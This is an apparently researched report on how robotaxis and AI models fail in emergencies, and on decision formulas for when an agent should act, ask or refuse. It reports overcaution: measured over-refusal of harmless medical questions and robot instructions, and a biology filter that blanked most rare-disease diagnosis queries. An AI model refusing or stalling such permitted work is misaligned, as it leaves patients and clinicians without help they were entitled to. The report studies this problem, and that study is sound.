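Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. Koopman argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

According to Waymo's timeline, the company was already bringing cars back by 3 pm because of power cuts at its facilities, but it kept taking passengers for almost three more hours. Suspending the service at 5:55 pm didn't clear the streets immediately, since cars returning to a depot had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Suspending it earlier would have given them time to return before the surge.

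Waymo's managers gave three reasons for waiting, according to The Voice of San Francisco: the cars had coped at first, the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, and Waymo wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Some passengers had few alternatives, because the power cut had also disrupted trains. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new passengers while it finished the trips already under way.

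The design of the cars mattered more than Koopman's description might suggest. Waiting in a junction is tolerable for ten seconds but not ten minutes, so a car that waits there depends on how quickly people answer, and the number of workers on duty is part of its safety design. Smith has long argued that the industry's standard should set a minimum for the "minimal risk condition", its term for a safe state. On this view, a car that pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not has not reached that condition. Waymo's cars were able to pull over and park, and the company eventually told them to.

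William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and argued that the jams could have been avoided if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the extra layer of checking. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but some may have involved a remote worker's answer. Judging the checks would require data from Waymo on how often a worker told a car not to go, and how often that car would otherwise have gone. If workers almost always approve, the checks prevent little harm and are not worth a long wait.

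### What Waymo changed, and what the city asked

Waymo has added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. Staff can also now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

The second change is better than just making the cars less cautious. A signal that looks dark may have failed by itself, or the car's cameras may have missed a working light. If the whole district has lost power, the signal is probably dark for everyone, and a four-way stop is the right response. Information about the outage can therefore reduce false blocks without causing as many missed ones as less caution would. It would help less after an earthquake, when cars might meet rubble, smoke and crowds as well as dark signals.

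Waymo apologised to San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, at their hearing on 2 March 2026 and took responsibility for poor communication. It described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. City departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing.

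In January, Waymo told the state regulator that only a "small number of instances" of obstruction had occurred and withheld the number of stopped cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the count three weeks later. SFMTA still wants the location and duration of each stop, which would let the city work out which junctions to protect in the next emergency.

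The city had already had trouble with Waymo's hotline on 8 June 2025. While the city's emergency centre was active that day, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The mayor had to contact the company directly again in December, which suggests that Waymo had not fixed the hotline.

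### When pulling over causes the harm

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a junction, but it can also injure people. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but also hit the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about six metres.

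Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

Many of the Waymos should have moved, but the Cruise car should have stayed still. Pulling over was the wrong response with a person under the car, though it is sensible after a minor scrape because it clears the road. The car should have located the pedestrian before moving again. If it couldn't, waiting even several minutes for a human answer would have been much better than moving, because rescuers could have reached the pedestrian while the car stood still.

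### Other obstructions and the rules that followed

Robotaxis continued to get in the way of emergency crews in 2026. On 1 March, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that towing crews removed several Waymos in San Francisco after the cars' batteries died in heavy Fourth of July traffic. Faster answers from remote workers would not have got those cars moving.

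On 8 July, the US road safety regulator wrote to driverless car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. NHTSA (2026) describes cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter gives no totals, so it can't show how common these problems are per trip. Because the cases include both cars that stopped in the way and cars that failed to stop soon enough, making every car quicker to stop might keep more of them out of emergency scenes but leave more ambulances stuck.

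California has responded with rules on communication, staffing and penalties:

- **Reaching a person.** Since 1 July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has required companies to run a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Police can also cite the manufacturer for a driverless car's traffic violations, as Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, reports.
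- **Clearing an area.** An analysis by the California Legislature describes emergency directives under which a company must tell its cars to leave an area within two minutes of receiving a message.
- **Helping on the spot.** A second law, SB 1246, adds emergency duties for companies. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Senator Dave Cortese's office's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* lists an on-site contact for emergency crews and a duty to tell local authorities where cars are during a system-wide failure.
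- **Paying for delays.** SB 1246 also allows fines of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

The 30-second rule addresses the hours that dispatchers spent on hold, but the person who answers must also be able to move the car, and San Francisco's firefighters report that remote operators sometimes can't. The two-minute rule has a similar weakness, because a company can send the instruction on time even if the car is stuck and can't follow it.

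A 30-minute threshold for fines is very long when a car is blocking a fire engine. Records of the Grant Avenue fire show a car in the way for at least ten minutes, which would not have been enough for a fine. The threshold protects companies from penalties for brief stops they could not prevent, but it gives them little financial reason to shorten a 20-minute obstruction.

SB 1246 comes closer to addressing the cause of the backlog. CalMatters quotes its requirement for enough communications capacity to handle the "maximum number of concurrent remote assistance or teleoperations sessions". Planning for the maximum is better than planning for the average, but a car with a perfect connection will still wait if no worker is free. Staffing therefore needs to match the same peak.

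Texas now requires robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A letter from a US senator who investigated remote assistance reports that companies' standards for remote assistance workers vary widely and urges NHTSA to examine them (Markey, 2026). A bill in Congress would set requirements for hotlines and for training emergency crews. SFMTA wants regulators to go further and make companies test their emergency plans with the city, including on the road, and expand those plans as their fleets grow.

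## When do language models refuse or stall in an emergency?

When someone asks a language model for urgent help, the person waits for the system, whereas Waymo's cars blocked streets while waiting for people to respond. The model may refuse a legitimate request, give a hedged answer, or send the person elsewhere when minutes matter. It may also be unavailable because of an outage, a blocked account or a safety filter that has stopped working.

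### Most models rarely refuse medical questions

*HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, its newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash refused none. About 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu.

In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test built from 610 mental health conversations, only two models refused any. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication or requests from someone writing as a clinician. Claude Fable 5 refused three, all about neurodegenerative disease. Each model answered the conversations that the other refused.

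Refusals seem to be more common when a model controls equipment. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients, and on average they refused 11.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model refused only 0.2% of medical exam questions. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a model that answers readily in conversation may still refuse to operate equipment.

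The robot test also measured how often models obeyed harmful instructions. The Claude, GPT-5 and stronger Gemini models obeyed the fewest. Most of them refused harmless instructions no more often than models that obeyed many more harmful ones, so a model can be safer without refusing more harmless requests.

Models that always answer can be dangerous too. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence, and they often followed it. A check of 1,600 sampled answers found no refusals, even for potentially hazardous questions.

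### How a biology filter blocked medical questions

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, was a large exception. Okonkwo and colleagues tested it on eight sets of biomedical questions, along with two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. These are the results for the four text-only sets:

| Question set | What it tests | Fable 5's refusals | Highest rate among the other models |
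|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing exam | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| PubMedQA | Conclusions of research papers | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| MedXpertQA | Specialist exams | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% | 0.0% |

The refused questions weren't especially hard. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, all three other models answered 215 correctly.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's biology filter was responsible, because the questions looked nothing like the weapons-related material it was meant to catch. Anthropic largely settled this in August with *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

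The filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. When it detects a forbidden topic, it is supposed to pass the request to a less capable Claude model. This is a sensible fallback, since most people would get a slightly worse answer instead of none. But the researchers saw no sign of it when they used the API, the connection through which other companies' software reaches the model. All 1,945 refusals were labeled as coming from Fable 5, and every refused RareBench case came back blank. Hospital software that relied on the fallback could have shown a doctor an empty screen.

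RareBench tests whether a model can suggest likely diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. When the researchers repeated the refused cases with plainer wording, Fable 5 refused 91% of them again. The rate was 99.7% in a group of mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, and 48.8% in another group, where the cases it answered were almost all adult autoimmune diseases. The paper attributes these two rates to the first run, but the group figures add up to the total for the repeat. Some of the metabolic disorders can put a baby in a crisis that needs treatment within hours, so wrongly refusing those cases could be dangerous.

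Many of the other refused questions had little to do with urgent care. On MedQA, 92.3% came from the basic science part of the exam. The researchers also ran each question only once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If MedQA refusals fell by the same proportion, the rate would drop from 17.4% to 2.6%. The Axios article *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) calls such blocks a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the blocks were one reason the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude.

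Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the company doesn't say how often the classifier misses them. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up.

Toxicology requests still go to the weaker model. This is reasonable if someone is designing a poison, but an emergency doctor also needs toxicology to treat a poisoned patient. Anthropic wants to support clinical work, so the classifier has to distinguish between these uses.

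### How well chatbots recognise emergencies

*Triage* means deciding how urgently someone needs care. A chatbot *undertriages* if it makes a problem seem less urgent than it is, and *overtriages* if it makes the problem seem more urgent. Overtriage, the cautious error, can crowd emergency departments, but it doesn't delay care for the person asking.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 30 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood tests. The study varied each version in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

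In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital. Healthcare Brew (2026) and others reported the 52%, but the 64 responses came from only two scenarios:

| Scenario | Undertriaged, symptoms only | Undertriaged, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

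The extra test results worsened the chatbot's advice on diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. One response called normal potassium and creatinine levels reassuring. In the asthma scenario, the chatbot mentioned a warning sign of respiratory failure and then discounted it.

The researchers also tested the chatbot on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and none of its 128 responses undertriaged the patient. The undertriage rate across all six emergencies was 17%, but neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate for real patients, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The chatbot recognised the textbook emergencies but often missed the danger when a patient's condition was getting worse.

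It also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses about people who could have stayed at home. Most of those 83 advised a routine appointment, and none advised going to an emergency department.

The service's suicide-helpline banner was erratic. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when lab results were left out and in none of the 16 when normal results were included, although the results had no bearing on his risk of suicide.

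Other tests have found fewer errors. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* gave five emergencies to ChatGPT, Gemini and the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the UK's urgent advice service. Both chatbots sent all five patients to hospital, while NHS 111 referred the patient with acute glaucoma to a nurse by phone. Both chatbots recommended more urgent care than needed for a kidney infection.

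*Large language models for late-life depression* found undertriage in 10% of ChatGPT's responses, 16% of Gemini's and 22% of those from the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Overtriage ranged from 8% to 11%.

A chatbot's errors should also be compared with those of the people who would otherwise do the job. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians' triage decisions for 76.1% of children, while nurses agreed with them for 53.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The study used the physicians' decisions as the standard, so it can't show when physicians were wrong.

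*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found undertriage rates of 2% to 17% and overtriage rates of 8% to 29%. None of the studies it reviewed reported a serious injury due to AI triage. In one study, 53% of the patients the tool judged to need emergency care did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, so even a correct answer may not get someone to hospital.

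Hedging is harder to measure. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot choose a single level, so they could not record advice such as "go to hospital if your breathing gets worse". The depression test gives some indication of hedging, since only 12 of ChatGPT's 30 responses to crises and 4 of Doubao's 30 were complete.

*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tested hedging in cancer care by asking models to identify treatments that had good evidence but needed a specialist's review. GPT-4o mislabelled 59 of the 60 cases in one set-up and all 60 in another. The paper calls these errors "over-refusal", but its count also includes any treatments the model labelled as fully supported, which is the opposite error.

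### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, treats needless refusal as a real drawback. Whatever a business has told it to do, Claude should tell users what it can't help with and, when a life is at risk, point them to emergency services or basic safety information.

Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, the model should respond to signs of imminent physical harm with warnings, resources or suggestions for getting help. For medical questions, the preferred response gives useful information and explains its limits.

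These rules govern what the model writes, but a separate filter can block a request before the model writes anything. If one of the blank RareBench replies had concerned a real baby in crisis, it would have fallen short of Anthropic's own minimum. Developers could reduce this problem by having the filter return a fixed message with emergency advice whenever it blocks a medical request.

Both companies also have rules for agents that work by themselves. Anthropic's constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask without stopping, keep its choices reversible, and continue with other work in the meantime. It says pausing is most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. OpenAI similarly expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

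This advice, like Claude Code's default of denying unreviewed actions, suits work that can wait. An agent managing a drug infusion would also need information about how much time it has to act, which a general rule can't provide.

### When the filter or the model is down

If a safety classifier stops responding, the supplier can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The supplier then has to block everything or let everything through unchecked, unless it has a second filter or a weaker model that is safe to use without a filter. In an emergency, holding requests until the classifier recovers can have the same effect as refusing them.

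Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *D* the average damage if one gets through, and *C* the average cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking everything is better if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If one request in 100,000 is harmful, *D* must be about 100,000 times *C* to justify blocking every request. *D* could easily be that large for a public chatbot that can help with biological weapons. A hospital's drug reference tool has known users and a narrow purpose, so *p* and *D* are lower, while *C* is higher. The same supplier could reasonably fail closed for the public and open for the hospital. But *p* may rise during an outage if people learn that nobody is checking requests.

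An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, shows how a broken filter can stop legitimate users. On 18 November 2025, a file that its bot filter needed grew to twice its normal size and exceeded a built-in limit. According to Cloudflare, its newer software crashed and returned errors. Its older software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked people. Many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Cloudflare later decided that when such filters fail, they should return to their last good settings or let traffic through without a score.

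Hospitals and emergency services can't control how their suppliers' systems fail, so their own software should have:

- **A short time limit.** If the model doesn't answer an urgent request within a few seconds, the software should tell staff that it is unavailable.
- **Local information.** Staff need dose tables, protocols and phone numbers that work without the model or an internet connection.
- **An independent backup.** A second model is much less useful if it relies on the same network. In the Cloudflare outage, someone using the ChatGPT website with Claude's as a backup could have lost both.
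- **Practice without the model.** Staff should rehearse the manual procedure before they need it.

These preparations also help if a supplier blocks an account or withdraws a model, though the interruption may last much longer. Okonkwo and colleagues note that public API access to Fable 5 was restored on 1 July 2026, three weeks after the model's release. A hospital that built a service on it in June might have needed a replacement for days or weeks.

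### Why a harmful refusal is hard to trace

No published record traces a death or injury to a language model's refusal or outage. The evidence of harm from bad answers is clearer. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, describes a man who consulted ChatGPT and then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning and needed hospital treatment.

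Unlike bromide, a chatbot's refusal leaves nothing that doctors can test for. After a refusal, a person may try another chatbot, call a relative or wait. If they get worse, their medical notes will probably record the illness but not the refusal, just as they would probably omit a drug dose that a pump had blocked.

To link an injury to a refusal, investigators would need the timestamped request and reply, an account of what the person did next, and the time treatment began. A clinician would then have to judge whether an earlier answer would have changed the outcome. Developers may have the conversation and hospitals may have the treatment record, but normally neither sees both. Emergency departments could start by asking patients who arrive late whether they consulted a chatbot and what it told them. The answers would reveal cases of false reassurance as well as refusals.

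## How should an agent weigh acting, asking and refusing?

An AI agent that receives an urgent request can act on it, ask a person first, or refuse, and any of these can cause harm. The standard way to compare them is by *expected harm*, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A fair comparison counts the harm of doing nothing and of waiting, as well as the harm of a wrong action.

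### The harm of each choice

The comparison needs six numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the proposed action is wrong |
| *H* | Harm if a wrong action goes ahead |
| *N* | Harm if a needed action never happens |
| *d* | Harm per minute of delay to a needed action |
| *t* | Minutes until an answer arrives |
| *m* | Share of wrong actions that the reviewer misses |

Acting does harm only if the action is wrong, so its expected harm is

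*pH*.

Refusing does harm only if someone needed the action:

(1 − *p*)*N*.

Asking can do harm in two ways. A needed action happens *t* minutes late, and the reviewer lets some wrong actions through. The total is

(1 − *p*)*dt* + *mpH*.

If the agent can't ask anyone, it should act when *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*N*, which is the same as

*p* < *N* ÷ (*N* + *H*).

If a missed action is as bad as a wrong one, the agent should act unless the action is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a missed action is nine times as bad, this threshold rises to 90%.

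Asking is better than acting as long as

*t* < (1 − *m*)*pH* ÷ ((1 − *p*)*d*).

This limit is the time budget.

### An example

Suppose that an agent controls a hospital's locked drug cabinet, and a message asks it to release a drug for a patient who is getting worse. One such request in ten is wrong, so *p* is 0.1. A wrong release does 40 units of harm, and never giving a needed drug does 100. Each minute of delay does 5. A pharmacist who reviews the request misses a fifth of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented, as are those in the two variations beside it:

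| | Urgent request | Slower illness | Urgent, with many false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| *d* | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Harm from acting | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Harm from refusing | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Harm from asking | 4.5*t* + 0.8 | 0.045*t* + 0.8 | *t* + 6.4 |
| Ask if the answer comes within | 43 seconds | 71 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| Otherwise | Act | Act | Refuse |

In the first case, refusing does more than twenty times as much expected harm as acting. If the pharmacist takes five minutes to answer, asking does 23.3 units of harm, almost six times as much as releasing the drug immediately.

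Without the drug, the second patient would end up just as badly off, but would get worse a hundred times more slowly, so the agent can wait a hundred times longer for an answer.

In the third case, people have learned that the cabinet opens for anyone who writes "urgent". For every 90 genuine requests there are now 360 wrong ones, up from 10, so acting has become the worst choice. But one request in five still comes from a patient who needs the drug, so the agent should refuse only if nobody can check within about 15 minutes.

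### When asking is worth the wait

For any given wait, asking is best when the agent is unsure, and the range narrows as the wait gets longer. With the urgent patient's numbers, the ranges are:

| Wait for an answer | Act if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Refuse if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14% | 14% and 92% | 92% |
| 5 minutes | 44% | 44% and 90% | 90% |
| 10 minutes | 61% | 61% and 86% | 86% |
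| 15 minutes | 70% | 70% and 76% | 76% |
| 16 minutes or more | 71% | Never | 71% |

The range shrinks to zero when *t* reaches (1 − *m*)*N* ÷ *d*, which is 16 minutes here. Beyond that, asking is never the best choice, however uncertain the agent is.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test before deciding when the probability is between them. For the agent, the question to the pharmacist replaces the test, and 1 − *p* replaces the probability of disease. Like a test whose result wouldn't change the treatment, a question is useless if no answer would change what the agent does.

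*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an AI agent that can pass its task to a more reliable one. Leaving aside the cost of finishing the work, the junior agent should escalate when its estimated chance of being right falls below

*q* − *γ* ÷ *L*,

where *q* is the senior agent's chance of being right, *γ* is the cost of escalating and *L* is the cost of an error.

An automated reviewer can be useful in an emergency even if it is much less accurate than a person. Suppose a second AI system answers the cabinet agent in five seconds but misses half of the wrong requests. Asking that system causes about 2.4 units of expected harm, compared with 4 for acting without asking and 5.3 for waiting a minute for the pharmacist. The second system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

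### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that the reviewer never rejects a needed action. If the pharmacist wrongly rejected 2% of genuine requests, the time limit for the urgent patient would fall from 43 seconds to 19. This small error rate has a large effect because a false block is so harmful here.

They also assume that a wrong request means nobody needed anything. But when a nurse requests the wrong drug, the patient may urgently need a different one, so refusing or answering slowly can also do harm.

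Harm from delay doesn't always build up steadily, either. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013; first presented in 1997) describes some delays that do more harm with every minute and others that do almost none until a deadline and a great deal after it. With a deadline, the average wait matters less than the chance of a late answer. If a late drug is as bad as no drug, and waiting does no harm before the deadline, the cabinet agent should ask only if the chance of missing the deadline is below about 3.6%. Even without a deadline, a delay can't normally do more harm than a refusal, so *dt* should stop growing when it reaches *N*.

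The reviewer's time has a cost too, and *t* depends on how many other agents are asking, as Waymo found in San Francisco.

### How urgency changes the decision

A doctor who orders a test has to consider its reliability and risks. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, first presented in 1991, also counted the harm from each second of delay, measured in *micromorts*. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Their experimental system, Protos, diagnosed simulated emergencies by calculating a range for the probability of a disease and gradually narrowing it. At each step, it compared the benefit of a more precise answer with the harm from the delay needed to get it.

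In one case, a patient had very low blood pressure and a fast heartbeat, caused either by heart failure or by too little blood. The treatments conflict, since one removes fluid and the other adds it, and the wrong one could kill the patient. Protos calculated for 115 seconds before recommending treatment for heart failure. The researchers then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made that treatment lose value eight times as fast, and Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds. At the faster rate, waiting 115 seconds would have lost about 60% of the treatment's value, compared with about 21% for 30 seconds.

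A modern computer would finish that calculation almost immediately, but people haven't become any faster at answering questions.

Urgency also differs from severity. Horvitz and Seiver describe a computer model for deciding which injured people to take to hospital first. For an unconscious motorcyclist, the most likely diagnosis was severe, permanent brain damage, which faster treatment usually can't improve. The model also gave a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, for which speed matters a great deal. This less likely diagnosis justified taking the patient to hospital immediately.

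An agent should therefore estimate *d* by averaging over everything that might be wrong. If there is a 10% chance of a condition that does 30 units of harm a minute, and delay is otherwise harmless, *d* is 3. An agent that considered only the most likely diagnosis would set *d* to zero and wait.

### When the person may not answer

The formulas treat *t* as known, but a person may be asleep, busy or out of range. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. An early version learned when to leave a decision to its user, but then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. The limit then forced one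 assistant into a decision, and it wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

How well a time limit works therefore depends on the decision that follows it. Scerri and colleagues had the assistants plan a sequence of steps in advance. An assistant could ask its user, take the decision back after a set time, or postpone the meeting to allow more time. In planning, the assistants considered how likely the user was to reply, how good each party's decision would be, and how much the delay would harm everyone else.

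The same approach works for the drug cabinet. Suppose the agent asks the pharmacist about the first urgent request, waits 30 seconds and releases the drug if there is no reply. The expected harm is 3.05 if a reply comes at the end of the 30 seconds and 6.25 if none comes. Releasing the drug immediately has an expected harm of 4, so asking does less expected harm only if the chance of a reply within 30 seconds is above 70%. When false claims are common, the agent should instead refuse if no reply comes within 30 seconds, because refusing does less expected harm than releasing the drug.

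### When several agents share one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026), a paper by researchers at the University of Sydney and Amazon, models agents that compete for one person's attention. Each agent is missing one fact that it needs to finish its task. It can search existing records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the fact. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

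An agent with no other work left, whose question is waiting for a person who is busy, should search again if

*q* × (*η* + *w* ÷ *a*) > *c*.

Here *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds and *c* is its cost. A successful search saves the cost of the person's answer, *η*, and the cost of waiting for it. The person is available in any one period with chance *a*, so the expected wait is 1 ÷ *a* periods, each with a cost of *w*. If *η* = *w* = 1, *a* = 1/2 and *c* = 0.1, the agent should keep searching until *q* falls below 1/30.

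An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier than an idle one, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it is wasting people's time.

The order in which a person should answer agents' questions depends on all the tasks waiting. In one of the paper's examples, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, but its agent probably won't find the answer there. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent may find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task.

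Wang and colleagues built a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. It cost 18% to 31% less than simple rules such as always asking. Wang and colleagues also tested the policy with language model agents that chose suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, it saved an average of 11.2% compared with a policy that ignored the other agents. That average comes from only ten groups of tasks, and the savings varied widely between them.

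The policy also depends on good estimates of when people are available. When the estimate was too low, the policy's loss in the worst case was about 10% above the minimum possible.

In this model, every answer is correct (*m* is zero, in the terms of the drug cabinet) and an agent cannot act without one. The results can therefore help a hospital decide the order of its questions, but not when an agent should stop waiting and act.

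### Do language models ask when they should?

A formula is only useful if the agent follows it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. The researchers told each model how accurate such predictions were and let it act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. If an error costs *R* times as much as asking, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

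1 − 1 ÷ *R*.

For example, when an error costs four times as much as asking, this threshold is 75%.

Without information about costs, the models had very different thresholds for acting. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once its chance of being right passed about 53%, while four models needed more than 90%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and task condition.

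Telling GPT-5-mini the cost ratio and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, including on a task left out of the training. But its score fell to about 84% when it had to estimate how accurate its prediction was. Newer and larger models may do this better, but the result suggests that estimating accuracy is harder than doing the arithmetic.

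A model may also ask less often in practice than it recommends in theory. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios involving files, calendars, purchases and similar tasks. In the main test, the model saw a proposed action and chose to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In a second test, the model had to carry out 48 of the tasks itself with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question.

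All ten models asked for permission less often when carrying out tasks than when making judgments in a multiple-choice test. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of its tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways, and the task instructions never mentioned permission. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that an agent will ask as often as it did in a multiple-choice test.

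Pochampally also compared pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature. Making an action irreversible reduced how often models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough because about half of the pairs also differed in some other way. The human labels came from three computer science students, who often disagreed.

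The wording of a question matters when time is short. After a simple request for permission, a plain "yes" led the model to act 97.5% of the time. When the question was about timing, a plain "yes" led it to act only 33.3% of the time. When it didn't act, the reason was usually that "yes" didn't answer the question. A second round of questions could double the wait, so an agent in an emergency should ask a question that a person can answer in one word.

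Three of the models also took a test with written rules and made the right choice at least 97% of the time. This is a good reason to give an agent explicit thresholds and time limits instead of telling it to use good judgment. But waiting did no harm in either *DelegationBench* or the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, so neither measures how well models handle an emergency.

### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

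Nobody can say that a request is exactly 10% likely to be wrong, and a formula can make a guess look precise. However, the agent often needs to know only whether *p* is above or below a threshold. If it can't ask anyone about the first urgent request, it should release the drug whether *p* is 5% or 50%, because both are below the 71% threshold. Protos could likewise stop calculating as soon as every probability still in its range led to the same treatment.

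The choice is harder when the range includes a threshold. Suppose *p* could be anywhere from 5% to 30% and the pharmacist will answer in one minute. Acting does between 2 and 12 units of expected harm, and asking does between 5.2 and 5.9. The agent can't tell which is better, but asking is safer because it is never much worse than acting and may be much better.

The estimate also shouldn't come from the agent's own confidence, because the models often overestimated their accuracy. A hospital can instead review a sample of past requests and count how many were wrong. These counts will be unreliable for rare emergencies, so the hospital should use a wide range for those.

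### Catastrophic and irreversible outcomes

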